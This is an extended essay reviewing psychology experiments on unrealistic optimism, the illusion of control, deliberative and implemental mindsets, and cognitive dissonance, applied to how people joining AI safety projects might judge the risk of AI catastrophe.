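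Some egocentrism is also reasonable, because people who take no precautions raise the average risk. Someone who takes precautions may therefore be safer than average even if most other people take them too. To demonstrate an error, a researcher would have to show that people give others' precautions too little weight. Windschitl and colleagues found too much egocentrism when people predicted the winner of a contest between themselves and one opponent, but Harris and colleagues knew of no such demonstration for the life events that optimism researchers usually study.

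### The case for unrealistic optimism

James Shepperd, Neil Weinstein and two colleagues answered the criticism in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013). They argued that it mainly applies to group averages when people compare their risk with other people's, and that even there the problems are much less serious than they seem. People can also be optimistic compared with an objective standard. If a man's real risk is 15% and he says 5%, his estimate is too low, and the scale or sample can't explain the error.

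Harris and colleagues accept the distinction but point out that most research on optimism uses comparisons. Hahn and Harris also object to Shepperd and colleagues' definition of unrealistic optimism, which leaves open whether the optimism comes from wishes or from ordinary errors of thought. They write that if people are pessimistic about common bad events and rare good ones, it makes little sense to call the general tendency optimism.

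Studies with an objective standard don't clearly support the optimists' case either. *Breast cancer risk, worry, and anxiety* compares women's own estimates with risks calculated from statistical models, and reports that 81% of the women at low or average risk overestimated it. They put their lifetime risk at 46% on average, when it was below 15%. Women at high risk put theirs at 48%, so the estimates were almost unrelated to actual risk. *Accuracy of self-perceived risk perception of breast cancer development in Iranian women* also reports overestimates.

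In *Breast cancer risk perceptions of Turkish women attending primary care*, most women judged their risk accurately, but those at increased risk were more likely to be optimistic. Perhaps they were avoiding a frightening fact. But guesswork could produce a similar pattern, because people who don't know their risk will tend to guess too low if it is high and too high if it is low. Most women probably also feel that they have little control over breast cancer, so these studies can't settle whether feeling in control makes people misjudge their risk.

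Even lopsided comparisons can contain accurate information. *Association between unrealistic comparative optimism and self‐management* reports that 32% of 633 people with type 2 diabetes rated their risk of a heart attack as lower than other people's, and only 9% rated it as higher. Those who had already had a heart attack were more likely to choose "higher", and those on treatment for high blood pressure were less likely to choose "lower". The patients evidently used some of what they knew about their health. Researchers sometimes ignore such knowledge. *Are People Optimistically Biased about the Risk of COVID-19 Infection?* classed anyone who put their own risk below other people's as unrealistically optimistic, which would include a person whose risk was lower because they hardly left the house.

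Other evidence for an optimistic bias comes from the way people revise their estimates. In experiments by Tali Sharot and colleagues, people estimated their own chance of various misfortunes, learned how common each one was, and then estimated again. They changed their estimates more after good news than after bad.

Hahn and Harris object that the experimenters sorted the news wrongly. For example, a woman with no family history of cancer might put the average risk at 40% and her own at 25%, then learn that the average is 30%. This is good news, because the disease is rarer than she thought, and she should lower her estimate. The experimenters count it as bad news because 30% is more than 25%. Simulations that Hahn and Harris cite show that such sorting mistakes can make rational people look biased. Sharot's side has continued to argue that the bias is real.

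Outside the laboratory, people do sometimes seem to expect what they hope for. Hahn and Harris think this comes mostly from one-sided information. A football fan who reads mainly about his own team may judge what he reads quite fairly and still overrate the team. Simmons and Massey (2012) raise another doubt, which applies especially to events people can control. Someone who forecasts that she will finish a project by Friday may be setting an ambitious goal to spur herself on, in which case her forecast would be more optimistic than her belief.

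Wilson and VanderWeele (2024) argue in *Rational Optimism* that optimistic beliefs can be justified when they rest on facts about a person's resources or what she can do. The non-smoker's optimism could be justified in this way, but a gambler who trusts his own throw of the dice has no such facts to go on.

### What remains of the finding about control

The artefacts considerably weaken one part of the evidence. People are more optimistic about controllable events when they compare themselves with others, but people who judged their risk accurately would be too, so the pattern doesn't establish that perceived control makes anyone misjudge their risk.

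The correlations between perceived control and people's estimates of their own risk are less open to statistical objections, because they don't depend on whether a group's average falls below zero or on any comparison with other people. If people who feel more control over catching HIV put their own chance lower, a short scale or an unlucky sample is not a good explanation. But these people may still be right, since those who always use condoms have both more control and less risk. To find an error, researchers would need to know how much a person's control reduces their risk, and then show that the person's estimate is lower than this justifies. I would be surprised if nobody made this mistake, but comparative studies cannot measure how common or how large it is.

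Scale attenuation, minority undersampling and base-rate regression arise only when people compare themselves with others whose fates may differ from their own, so these three artefacts don't occur with a danger that everyone shares. If the engineer's estimate of an AI catastrophe falls from 20% to 10% after she joins a safety project, they cannot be the reason. But she also lacks the non-smoker's justification for a lower estimate, since joining gives her no protection that others don't also get.

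A different statistical effect could still mislead researchers studying people like her. These estimates probably rise and fall from month to month, and people are more likely to join a safety project when theirs is unusually high. A year later, many would give a lower number even if joining had no effect on their beliefs. To detect this, researchers would also have to follow people who were just as worried at the start but didn't join.

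## Experiments on the illusion of control

People who feel in control of a danger may really be safer, but people who pick their own tickets in a fair lottery are no more likely to win than people who receive theirs at random. An experimenter who knows the odds can therefore measure how much, if at all, people overestimate their chances when they pick their own tickets.

The American psychologist Ellen Langer made this kind of experiment famous. *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) defined the illusion as expecting a better chance of personal success than the real odds justify. In a game of skill such as tennis, a player has good reason to feel more confident against a nervous opponent, with a racket she chose and knows well, or after a lot of practice. Langer proposed that people carry this confidence over to games of chance that resemble games of skill. She expected competition, choice,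 familiarity and involvement to have this effect.

Ellen Langer tested the illusion of control in six studies. In one, people cut cards against an opponent who acted either confident or nervous. In others, they played a game of pure chance with or without practice, or received a three-digit lottery number either all at once or one digit a day. Receiving one digit a day kept the lottery on their minds for longer. People generally seemed more confident when a game looked more like a game of skill.

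### The lottery tickets

The best-known of these studies is about choice. Clark and Wohl (2021) describe how Langer offered office workers a lottery ticket for $1, in the form of a card with a picture of a football player. Of those who bought one, 27 chose their own card, and the others took the card they were given. Before the draw, the experimenter asked how much money they would want for their ticket. People who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the others. They were also twice as likely to refuse to sell, according to Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*

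Every card had the same chance of winning, but the difference in the prices Langer measured doesn't necessarily mean that people misjudged that chance, because they can want to keep a card for other reasons. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, suggest two. People who chose a card may have picked a player they liked. They may also have expected to feel worse if they sold the card and it then won, because people tend to anticipate more regret about things they actively decided.

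The size of the difference makes these explanations more plausible. If the office workers had set their prices in proportion to their chance of winning, those who chose a card must have estimated that chance at more than four times what the others did. Some people may believe this about a lottery, but it seems more likely that the workers were fond of the cards they had chosen.

In *Choice or no choice* (1995), Kühberger and colleagues also could not reliably reproduce Langer's effect, which they had wanted to use in a debate about how people predict one another's decisions.

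### What the meta-analyses measured

Two meta-analyses nevertheless support Langer. Presson and Benassi, in *Illusion of control* (1996), found the effect across a variety of tasks. They also noticed that few experimenters had asked people how much they thought they could influence the outcome, and that most had instead measured things like how well people thought they could predict it. Stefan and David (2013) pooled more recent experiments and found an average effect size (d) of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.75. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of that size means that the average person in the more confident group is more confident than about 73% of the other group.

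This is a substantial effect, but the average is hard to interpret. The experiments differed in what they changed and what they measured. Some gave people a choice, while others let them practise or made them succeed more often. If only one of these produces an illusion, the average can still be well above zero. Pooling also can't remove a flaw that many of the experiments share. If ticket prices partly reflect how much people like their tickets, pooling a hundred studies of ticket prices will give a very precise estimate of the combined effect of liking and the illusion of control, but it won't separate them. Journals' preference for positive results may also have raised the average.

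The outcome measure matters particularly for estimates of catastrophe, which people give as probabilities. Presson and Benassi argued that the illusion looks weaker when experimenters ask for the probability of success, because the question makes people realise that their involvement can't have changed the odds. If so, a person could behave as if she had some control over a lottery and still state the odds correctly when asked.

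### What people will pay for control

Economists have tried to avoid these problems by using real money. If people think that rolling the dice themselves improves their chances, they should be willing to pay to do it.

Charness and Gneezy (2010) tested the illusion of control with a game in which participants picked three winning numbers out of six before someone rolled a die. When rolling it themselves was free, 68% wanted to, but only 9% did when it cost 5% of the money they had received for the experiment. Filippin and Crosetto (2016) report these figures in *Click'n'Roll* and add that people who preferred to roll the die didn't invest more in the game than those who did not.

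A price of 5% is low enough to make this informative. Suppose someone has $10 and a 50% chance of turning it into $25. Paying 50 cents to roll the die would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of winning by about two or three percentage points. Most people in the experiment apparently expected a smaller increase, if any.

So many people may have wanted to roll the die when it was free because they enjoyed it, or because they trusted the experimenter a little less than themselves. Li (2011) found that some people would pay for control over a lottery, but others would pay to avoid choosing the numbers, or to let a coin toss decide who chose them. Even among those who wanted control, fewer than 5% thought it would improve their chances. Poon (2011) found that most people were indifferent to having control. Filippin and Crosetto knew of one exception among experiments with real money. Fellner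 (2009) found that control over how chance decided the outcome did affect how people invested.

Filippin and Crosetto suspected that economists had tested the wrong kind of control. Most of the economists' experiments let people roll the dice but gave them no more say than usual in shaping the gamble itself. Filippin and Crosetto therefore ran an experiment with 331 people in Jena, Germany. Each participant saw 100 boxes on a screen and decided how many to collect, earning 10 cents for each. One box contained a bomb, and anyone who collected it lost everything. Two ten-sided dice determined the bomb's location only after the participant had stopped collecting.

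In the standard version, the computer collected one box a second until the participant pressed "stop", and an experimenter rolled the dice. In two other versions, participants rolled the dice themselves, either after two practice rolls or after getting to know the dice before the game began. In the last version, participants clicked to collect each box, but the experimenter rolled the dice.

| Version | Boxes collected | Estimated chance of avoiding the bomb |
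|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.2 | 51.8% |
| Rolling the dice | 50.3 | 50.6% |
| Rolling familiar dice | 49.2 | 51.1% |
| Clicking on each box | 47.1 | 51.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The estimates were also accurate. Someone who collects 49 boxes has a 51% chance of avoiding the bomb, and the average error in each version was less than two percentage points. Rolling the dice didn't make these participants any more optimistic, which makes it harder to rely on the familiar example of gamblers who trust their own throw, though some gamblers surely do.

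Filippin and Crosetto wondered whether real money makes people think more carefully. Dunn and Wilson (1990) had found a weaker illusion when the stakes were higher, although the money was hypothetical. But high stakes can't fully explain the absence of an illusion, because Klusowski and colleagues later found none with prizes as small as 20 cents.

Active involvement may also make people take more risks without giving them an illusion of control. In *Active involvement, not illusory control, increases risk taking in a gambling game*, Martinez, Bonnefon and Hoskens (2009) studied 100 people, varying whether they could choose their gamble and whether they handled the gambling device. People who could choose felt more in control but did not take more risks. Handling the device did increase risk taking, but not because people felt more in control. An experimenter who recorded only bets could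 easily have mistaken this effect of handling the device for an illusion of control.

### Does choosing change anyone's estimate?

Klusowski and colleagues began their research expecting to find that choice causes an illusion of control. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, most of them online, and registered their plans in advance. In each, they compared people who chose among equivalent options with people who received one at random.

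The first seven experiments used lotteries. In one, participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely they felt they were to win. Those who had chosen their numbers averaged 5.49, and those who had not averaged 5.45. In another, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of 50. It made no difference whether people chose before or after the computer had drawn the winning number.

The result was similar when people didn't know the odds. In one lottery, participants knew only that some of the numbers from 1 to 10 would win. People who chose their number bet 27 cents on average, and people who were given a number bet 28 cents. This lottery is more like estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe than an ordinary lottery is, because nobody knows the odds of a catastrophe either.

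Klusowski and colleagues then ran an experiment with chocolates, in case choice affects matters of taste more than matters of chance. They showed participants in a laboratory four chocolates that looked the same and told them the flavours might differ, though all four had the same flavour. Participants who chose their own chocolate did not expect to like it more than those who were given one at random, and did not like it more when they ate it.

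To test whether these measures were sensitive enough to detect an illusion, Klusowski and colleagues ran a lottery in which choice sometimes gave people real control. Being able to choose raised bets only when it did. When all six numbers had a 35% chance of winning, people bet 18 cents whether or not they could choose. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60% and participants knew which number had which chance, those who could choose bet 25 cents and the others bet 20.

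Participants finally showed an apparent illusion of control when they had to state probabilities. In one experiment, they saw three identical boxes, one of which contained a dollar. People who chose a box gave it a 35.6% chance of containing the money, while people who received a box gave it 32.1%. Presson and Benassi would have predicted the opposite, since the difference appeared when participants stated a probability but not when they answered other questions. However, 76% of the participants gave their box the correct one-in-three chance, so the difference must have come from the other 24%.

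Klusowski and colleagues thought that this minority had believed in one of the boxes from the start. Suppose that a quarter of people think the middle box has a 50% chance of containing the money, and the others 25% each. Everyone else correctly says 33.3%. If people can choose, all the believers take the middle box and say 50%, so the average estimate is:

*0.75 × 33.3% + 0.25 × 50% = 37.5%*

If people receive a box at random, only a third of the believers get the middle one, so their estimates average 33.3%, as do those of the whole group. People who choose their box therefore look about four percentage points more optimistic, even though choosing hasn't changed what anyone believes about the boxes.

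To test this explanation, Klusowski and colleagues needed to know what people thought before they had a box. In the last two experiments, with about 600 people each, some participants gave their probabilities before getting a box, some after choosing one and some after receiving one at random. Everybody learned that the three boxes had the same chance. If choosing creates an illusion, people should give their favourite box a higher probability after choosing it.

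| Average probability for the favourite box | Before getting a box | After choosing | After receiving one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 16 | 39.9% | 38.4% | 39.7% |
| Experiment 17 | 38.0% | 37.3% | 40.6% |

The figures after choosing were, if anything, slightly lower. Among those who had not yet got a box, 33% in one experiment and 26% in the other already thought, contrary to the instructions, that some boxes were more likely to win than others.

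This resembles the selection effect among people who join a safety project, except that the boxes are selected instead of the people. If members of a project feel more influential than outsiders, the project may have given them that feeling, or people who already felt influential may have been more likely to join.

Monson and colleagues repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 Americans, and excluded people who had misunderstood the task. The share of participants who gave the boxes unequal chances was 22.0% among those who had chosen a box, 22.2% among those who had received one and 20.7% among those who had done neither. The results were 50 times more likely if choosing a box had the same effect as receiving one than if the effects differed. This is stronger evidence that choosing makes no difference than the original experiment could provide, because a non-significant result may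 only mean that a study was too small.

Monson and colleagues also found that people who believed in fate, horoscopes and unlucky numbers were considerably more likely to give unequal chances, as were people with serious gambling problems. People who gambled without problems were less likely to do so than people who did not gamble. Choosing a lottery number seems mostly to give superstitious people an opportunity to act on what they already believe.

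Wohl and Enzle (2002), however, found in *The deployment of personal luck* that people who had a choice in a game of chance felt luckier and thought they were more likely to win. Their participants also acted as though they could pass their luck on to a wheel of fortune. A prior belief in lucky numbers might explain the first result, as it did with the boxes, but taking part might make people more optimistic if they think luck belongs to them rather than to a number.

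The effect of familiarity, like that of choice, has failed to replicate in a recent test. Chodzyńska and Polak (2020), in *Information about objective probability of a lottery and the illusion of control*, based their experiment on Langer's study of familiar and unfamiliar lottery symbols. Telling participants the odds weakened the illusion of control but did not remove it, so not all of them were as accurate as the participants in Jena.

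In most of these experiments, people made one quick choice and waited for the result. Monson and colleagues acknowledge that a longer or more absorbing task might have a different effect. Someone who works on a problem for a year makes many decisions and sees many results, and those results could give her a false sense of control.

### Acting often

Some psychologists have studied this kind of repeated experience by letting people try to cause something again and again, for instance by pressing a button to turn on a light. (Psychologists have also used such tasks to study how deciding and committing affect judgment.) Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, explain how to measure the real influence of an action in these tasks. For a medicine, it is the difference between two probabilities:

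*Δp = P(recovery with the medicine) − P(recovery without it)*

If 80% of patients recover with the medicine and 80% recover without it, Δp is zero and the medicine is useless. Yet a doctor who gives it to almost everyone will see most of her patients take it and get better. She may conclude that it works because she has seldom seen what happens without it.

Psychologists disagreed about why people have an illusion of control. Some thought that people want to feel in control because it protects their self-esteem, so they should be prone to the illusion only when they are the ones acting. Others thought that coincidences mislead people, so someone who only watches the same coincidences should make the same mistake.

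In an experiment by Alloy and colleagues (1985), people who acted overestimated their influence more than observers overestimated the influence of an outside event. This seemed to support the self-esteem view, but Alloy and colleagues asked the two groups different questions and did not report how often people had acted. The active group may simply have seen more coincidences.

Yarritu, Matute and Vadillo (2014) designed two experiments to separate personal involvement from how often people act. Yarritu's doctoral thesis, *La Ilusión Causal* (2012), describes them in detail. In the first experiment, 46 people imagined they were doctors treating a rare disease. They saw 100 patients one at a time, decided whether to give each one a medicine called Batatrim, and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The computer made 80% of patients recover in a fixed order, whatever the participant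 did.

Another 46 people only watched. The computer had stored each active participant's decisions and their results, and it showed them to a passive participant in a later session, so both members of each pair saw the same patients take the medicine and the same patients recover. At the end, everybody answered the same question about how effective the medicine was.

Both groups rated the medicine as fairly effective, and their ratings did not differ significantly. The active participants gave it to 59% of patients on average, but some gave it much more often than others. Ratings tended to be higher when the medicine was used more often (r = .48).

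Yarritu saw two weaknesses in this experiment. The instructions had told people to find out whether the medicine worked, so the active participants may not have cared much whether the patients recovered. The active participants had also chosen how often to use the medicine, so the correlation might not reflect an effect of using it often.

The second experiment dealt with both problems. Participants arrived in pairs and sat in neighbouring cubicles. One treated the patients while the other watched on a copy of the screen, so the active participant knew that someone was looking. The task was now to cure as many patients as possible, with a medicine that had no side effects. Some pairs received seven doses for every ten patients and others received three. Yarritu asked them to use every dose.

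If participants did so, and exactly 80% of patients recovered in every group, they would have seen these results:

| | Treated and recovered | Treated, not recovered | Untreated and recovered | Untreated, not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven doses per ten patients | 56 | 14 | 24 | 6 |
| Three doses per ten patients | 24 | 6 | 56 | 14 |

In both rows, 80% of patients recover whether or not they are treated. But people with seven doses see 56 treated patients recover, while people with three doses see only 24. Mapping Ignorance's *The illusion of control* explains that having few doses more or less forced people to test what happens without the medicine.

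People in the pairs that used more doses rated the medicine clearly higher, whether they had treated the patients or only watched. Treating the patients instead of watching made no significant difference to the ratings. But the active participants felt more involved in curing the patients, rating their involvement at 67 out of 100, compared with 46 for the observers. Yarritu left out 11 of the 50 pairs because the active member had used too few doses, but including them did not change the results.

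This is good evidence that coincidences can produce the illusion without a threat to a person's self-esteem. The evidence that involvement has no effect is weaker, because 39 pairs are too few to rule out a small effect. The participants also rated the medicine and not themselves, so those who treated the patients could have felt more powerful without rating Batatrim any higher. Moreno Fernandez, Blanco and Matute (2019) found that involvement did affect the strength of the illusion in children (*Children's Perceptions of Control Are Modulated By Personal Involvement*).

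Involvement can also have an indirect effect. Matute and colleagues point out that people who badly want a result tend to act often, so they see more coincidences. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control*, which used a similar medical task, reports a correlation of .42 between how often people gave the medicine and how much control they thought they had. When a medicine has side effects, people use it less and are less likely to believe wrongly that it works. Depressed people also tend to act less in these tasks, which may partly explain why they sometimes judge their lack of control more accurately than others do.

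In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade* (2020), people who tried to light a bulb reported more control the more often it lit up. According to *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency*, people felt most in control when their successes became more frequent over time, although they did not remember having more successes overall.

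Some of these mistakes are fairly reasonable. A light that comes on at random will sometimes, by chance, come on more often after a button press than at other times. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* (2020) found that people's feelings of control followed these accidental patterns. In simulations, sensitivity to such patterns produced illusions of control without any additional bias. People may be reading the evidence quite well but have too little of it to recognise a coincidence.

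### Underestimating real control

Most experiments after Langer gave people no control, so they could hardly have shown anyone underestimating it. Gino, Sharek and Moore, in *Keeping the illusion of control under control* (2011), therefore varied how much control people had. Participants pressed buttons that might or might not have an effect and judged how much control they had. They overestimated their control when they had little, as in earlier experiments, but underestimated it when they had a lot.

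Uncertainty can explain why people overestimate their control when they have little and underestimate it when they have a lot. Suppose people have only a vague idea of how much control they have, and guess halfway between the truth and 50%. Someone with no control will then guess 25%, and someone with 90% control will guess 70%, even if neither wants to feel powerful. People overestimate how common rare diseases are for much the same reason.

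Given the result, experiments with lotteries and useless medicines may show that people are poor judges of their influence, without showing that they generally exaggerate it. Whether someone is likely to exaggerate depends on how much influence they really have. The engineer who joins a safety project probably has very little influence over whether AI causes a catastrophe, so she is more likely to overestimate it than to underestimate it. The head of a leading AI company has much more influence and might underestimate it.

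### When a false sense of control appears

Choosing between equivalent options doesn't seem to give most people a false sense of control, and neither does rolling the dice themselves. The experiments that best separate beliefs about the odds from liking, regret and superstition find little or no effect. I trust them more than the average d of 0.62, which includes many experiments that did not separate these things. The evidence on familiarity is mixed. Langer may still be right about competition, which these newer experiments hardly test.

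A false sense of control is much more likely when people act often, the result they want is common anyway, and they rarely see what happens if they do nothing. Work on AI safety can meet all three conditions. People in the field work on the problem nearly every day, there has been no extinction so far, and nobody can observe the same years without their work, so they might easily give it too much credit. But an outsider who follows the field closely also sees the work coincide with survival, so this kind of illusion does not require joining a project.

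Even a strong illusion of this kind need not make anyone underestimate the risk. Someone who wrongly believes that Batatrim works can still correctly predict that about 80% of the patients she sees will recover, because her mistake is about why they recover. Similarly, if the engineer believed that her project had reduced the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10% when the chance had been 10% all along, her estimate of the current risk would still be correct.

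## What deciding and committing do to judgment

When the engineer accepts a job at an AI safety project, she stops asking whether to take it and starts planning how to do it well. She also gives up whatever else she could have done that year. Either change might affect how she judges the danger, even if she never feels able to influence it.

### Weighing a decision and carrying it out

Gollwitzer and Keller (2016) argue in *Mindset Theory* that people adjust their thinking to the stage they have reached in pursuing a goal. Someone who is still deciding needs to find out whether the goal is worth pursuing, so she considers its advantages and drawbacks fairly evenly. Psychologists call this the deliberative mindset. Once she has decided, she has to work out when, where and how to act, and renewed doubts would only delay her. In this implemental mindset, she thinks more about the goal's advantages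 than its drawbacks and is more optimistic about reaching it.

The theory also holds that people carry a mindset over to questions unrelated to their decision. Gollwitzer and Kinney (1989) tested this with a task much like those in experiments on the illusion of control. Some participants first weighed up an unresolved personal problem, such as whether to move to another city. Others planned a project they had already settled on. Everyone then tried to turn on a light by pressing a button or leaving it alone. Whatever they did, the light came on 75% of the time for some participants and 25% for others. When it came on often, the planners thought they were controlling it, but the people who had been weighing a decision did not.

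In *Why We Thought That Action Mind-Sets Affect Illusions of Control*, Gollwitzer (2003) restates the hypothesis that weighing a decision lets people assess their control accurately. The experiment can't quite establish this because nobody had any control over the light, so someone who was merely gloomy would also have looked accurate.

In *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions*, Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995) used the same exercises to study estimates of risk. In one study, 70 people, nearly all of them students, either weighed a decision or planned a project. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they and the average student were to experience eight misfortunes. Four were fairly controllable, such as divorce and a drinking problem, and four were not, such as diabetes and losing a limb. Another 31 students did neither exercise.

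Keller and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Mindsets Affect Risk Perception and Risk-Taking Behavior*, repeated the study with 114 German high school students and a partly different list of misfortunes. Each score below is the gap between the two ratings, added up over four misfortunes. A higher score means more comparative optimism.

| | Weighing a decision | Neither exercise | Planning a project |
|---|---|---|---|
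| 1995, controllable | 3.4 | 3.1 | 8.3 |
| 1995, uncontrollable | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 2017, controllable | 5.6 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| 2017, uncontrollable | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

In both studies, the planners felt safer from controllable misfortunes than the people weighing a decision. If the effect is real, it is a clear case of optimism without evidence, because planning how to get into graduate school gives neither the planner nor an outsider a reason to expect the planner's marriage to be happier.

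The effect was less than half as large in the replication, and it disappeared for uncontrollable misfortunes. Keller and Gollwitzer expected mindset to matter more for controllable misfortunes, but that difference was not statistically significant. Both studies report only the gap between the two ratings, so the planners may not have lowered their estimates of their own risk.

It is also unclear which exercise changes people's judgment. In 1995, the students who did neither exercise gave much the same answers as those who were weighing a decision, which suggests that planning makes people more optimistic. But the students who did neither exercise answered in a classroom, while the others worked individually for half an hour or more. Keller and Gollwitzer tested all three groups in the same setting, and in a second experiment they had 75 university students pump up balloons on a screen. Each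 pump earned money, but the student lost the balloon's earnings if it burst. On the balloons that didn't burst, planners and students who had done neither exercise both averaged 46 pumps, while those who had weighed a decision averaged 38. In this experiment, it seems that weighing a decision made people more cautious and planning had no effect.

If weighing a decision makes people see more danger, the engineer's estimate from the week she considered the offer would be unusually high, and a lower estimate a month later, after she had joined, might only be a return to normal.

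### Does planning make people feel safer from the danger they are planning against?

Weinstein and Lyon (1999) tested the theory on people facing a real danger. In *Mindset optimistic bias about personal risk and health protective behaviour*, they studied 1,346 homeowners in an area with a high risk from radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses. The homeowners watched a video about the need to test for radon, a video about how to test, or both. If thinking about how to act made people feel safe, the video about how to test should have made them more optimistic. Weinstein and Lyon found no support for this, and concluded that optimism about one's own risk was a barrier to testing. According to Keller and Gollwitzer, homeowners who had decided to test saw themselves as more at risk than the undecided did.

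Keller and Gollwitzer reply that deciding to test differs from planning a project in detail, and that Weinstein and Lyon should have asked about unrelated risks. This is a fair defence of the theory, but the engineer is estimating the danger she has decided to work on, so she resembles the homeowners more than the high school students. People who decide to act against a danger often do so because they are worried about it, and that worry may easily outweigh any cheerfulness that comes from planning.

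Other results are mixed. Keller and Gollwitzer cite one study in which planning made women more willing to take hypothetical financial gambles but men less willing, and another that found no difference in risk taking. *The effects of pre-intervention mindset induction on a brief intervention*, a small trial with 66 university students, found no significant difference between the mindsets in how much risk people perceived in general.

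The evidence that planning makes people optimistic about the task itself is somewhat better. Brandstätter, Giesinger and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Deliberative Versus Implemental Mindsets in Time Prediction*, found that people in an implemental mindset expected to reach their personal goals sooner. Armor and Taylor (2003), in *The Effects of Mindset on Behavior*, had some participants consider whether a task was worth doing and others imagine carrying out a plan to complete it. The first group expected to do worse than the second, and did do worse.

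So the planners' optimism may have been partly justified, because planning or the confidence it gave them seems to have helped. The engineer may also be right to expect more of her work once she has a plan. But her plan affects the chance of an AI catastrophe far less than it affects whether she finishes by spring, so it can justify only a very small change in her estimate of that chance.

### Thinking again after the decision

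The engineer could try to correct for all this by asking herself now and then whether she made the right choice. In a third study, of 80 male students in Munich, Taylor and Gollwitzer asked some to think about a personal decision they had not yet made. They asked others to think about whether they had been right to choose a project, which some had begun and others had not. The students then wrote down what they had been thinking.

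The undecided students reported an average of 1.65 thoughts about advantages and 1.85 about drawbacks. Those who had chosen a project but not begun it reported 1.20 and 0.24, and those who had begun reported 0.62 and 0.14. The last group's minds also wandered most, to things like how nice the lecture hall was.

Some of this may reflect good decisions, since people tend to choose projects with few drawbacks. Taylor and Gollwitzer didn't follow the same students before and after a decision, so they couldn't separate the effect of deciding from differences between the projects. Still, most of the students didn't question their choice, even though they had explicit instructions to. Thinking again may even strengthen a commitment. Keller and Gollwitzer describe a 2012 experiment by Nenkov and Gollwitzer in which people who weighed up a goal they had already chosen felt more committed than people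 who weighed up a goal they were still undecided about.

This one-sidedness concerns whether the project is worthwhile, and it could move the engineer's estimate of catastrophe in either direction. One reason for the project is that it might make AI safer, and thinking only about that would lower her estimate. Another is that the danger is great enough to justify spending a year of her life on it, and thinking only about that could raise her estimate.

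### More confident after the bet

People can become more confident after a decision even when they have nothing left to plan. In *Postdecision Dissonance at Post Time*, Knox and Inkster (1968) asked people betting $2 on a horse to win at a Canadian racetrack to rate its chance on a scale from 1 to 7. The typical rating was 3.48, close to "fair", among 69 people interviewed just before betting, and 4.81, close to "good", among 72 others interviewed just after. Knox and Inkster found a similar difference at a second track.

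The bettors learned nothing about the horses in those few seconds, and they could do nothing to help their horse win. Knox and Inkster explained the change with the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger had proposed in 1957. According to Festinger, people feel uncomfortable when a belief conflicts with another belief or with something they have done, and they try to remove the conflict by changing whatever is easiest to change. A bettor can't take back a bet on a horse that may well lose, but he can decide that the horse is better than he thought.

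A selection effect might explain part of the difference, because different people answered before and after betting. Some of those interviewed on their way to the window may have switched to a horse they trusted more, or not bet at all. But at least one man became more confident in the same horse. He told one interviewer that it had a fair chance, then came back after betting and asked another to change his answer to "good", and then to "excellent".

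Elections are closer to the engineer's situation, because the result is the same for everyone and one person can hardly influence it. In *Post-decision Dissonance at the Polling Booth*, Frenkel and Doob (1976) questioned Canadian voters just before or just after they voted. Those who had already voted were more likely to think their candidate would win. If joining a safety project worked like this, the engineer would rate its chances of success higher as soon as she signed the contract, before doing any work that might make her feel in control.

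A bettor or voter has backed a particular outcome, and believing that it will happen makes the choice look sensible. It is less clear what an engineer who joins an AI safety project has backed. The racetrack findings suggest that her estimate of the risk of catastrophe should fall if she has backed the project's success, but rise if she has backed the claim that AI is dangerous.

### How well has dissonance theory held up?

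Much of the evidence for dissonance comes from experiments on "induced compliance", in which people argue for something they don't believe. Someone who chooses to do this should feel more dissonance than someone who had to, because she can't excuse it by saying she had no choice. She should therefore move her opinion further towards what she argued.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis et al., 2024) tested whether people change their opinion more when they choose to argue against it. The study had 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Some wrote an essay against their own opinion after being told they were free to refuse, others wrote one without being offered that choice, and a third group freely wrote about a neutral subject. Having a choice made no significant difference to people's opinions afterwards. But those who had argued against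 their own opinion ended up closer to the position they had defended than did those who wrote about a neutral subject.

This is a serious problem for the theory, because choice was supposed to create the dissonance. A supporter could reply that the second group may also have felt free to refuse, in which case both groups had similar amounts of dissonance. The result doesn't directly contradict the racetrack study, where nobody argued against their own beliefs. It does make dissonance a less convincing explanation of that study, but doesn't rule it out.

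The simplest explanation of what Vaidis and colleagues did find is that people persuade themselves when they look for arguments. This could affect the engineer whether or not she feels any dissonance. She may raise her estimate of the risk if she spends the year writing articles about how dangerous AI is, or lower it if she spends the year telling funders how well her safety method works. Two people who joined the same project on the same day could change their estimates in opposite directions because one works in communications and the other in the laboratory.

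### Justifying a sacrifice

Dissonance theory also predicts that people value something more if they suffered to get it. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills invited 63 female students to join a discussion group about sex. Some first had to pass an embarrassing test by reading obscene words and explicit passages aloud to the male experimenter. Others took a much milder test or none. All of them then listened to the group's deliberately dull discussion of the sexual behaviour of animals. The women who had taken the embarrassing test rated the discussion at 97.6 on average, compared with 81.8 after the mild test and 80.2 after no test.

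Psychologists call this effort justification. Perhaps the women who had embarrassed themselves needed to believe that the group was worth it. They may also have been relieved that the discussion was so harmless. To rule out explanations like relief, Gerard and Mathewson (1966) replaced the embarrassing test with electric shocks. They found that people who had received strong shocks to join a group liked it more than people who had received the same shocks for another reason.

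An engineer who gave up a better salary might similarly need to believe that the danger justified the sacrifice. If she decided that AI was never very dangerous, she would have to accept that she gave up the money for nothing. So she has a motive to keep her estimate of the risk high, and the motive is stronger the more she gave up.

The effort-justification experiments, however, measured how much people liked a group, not how probable they thought an event was. Liking is also an easier way to justify effort than lowering an estimate of risk. The engineer can tell herself that her colleagues are wonderful and that she has learned a great deal, without changing her estimate of catastrophe.

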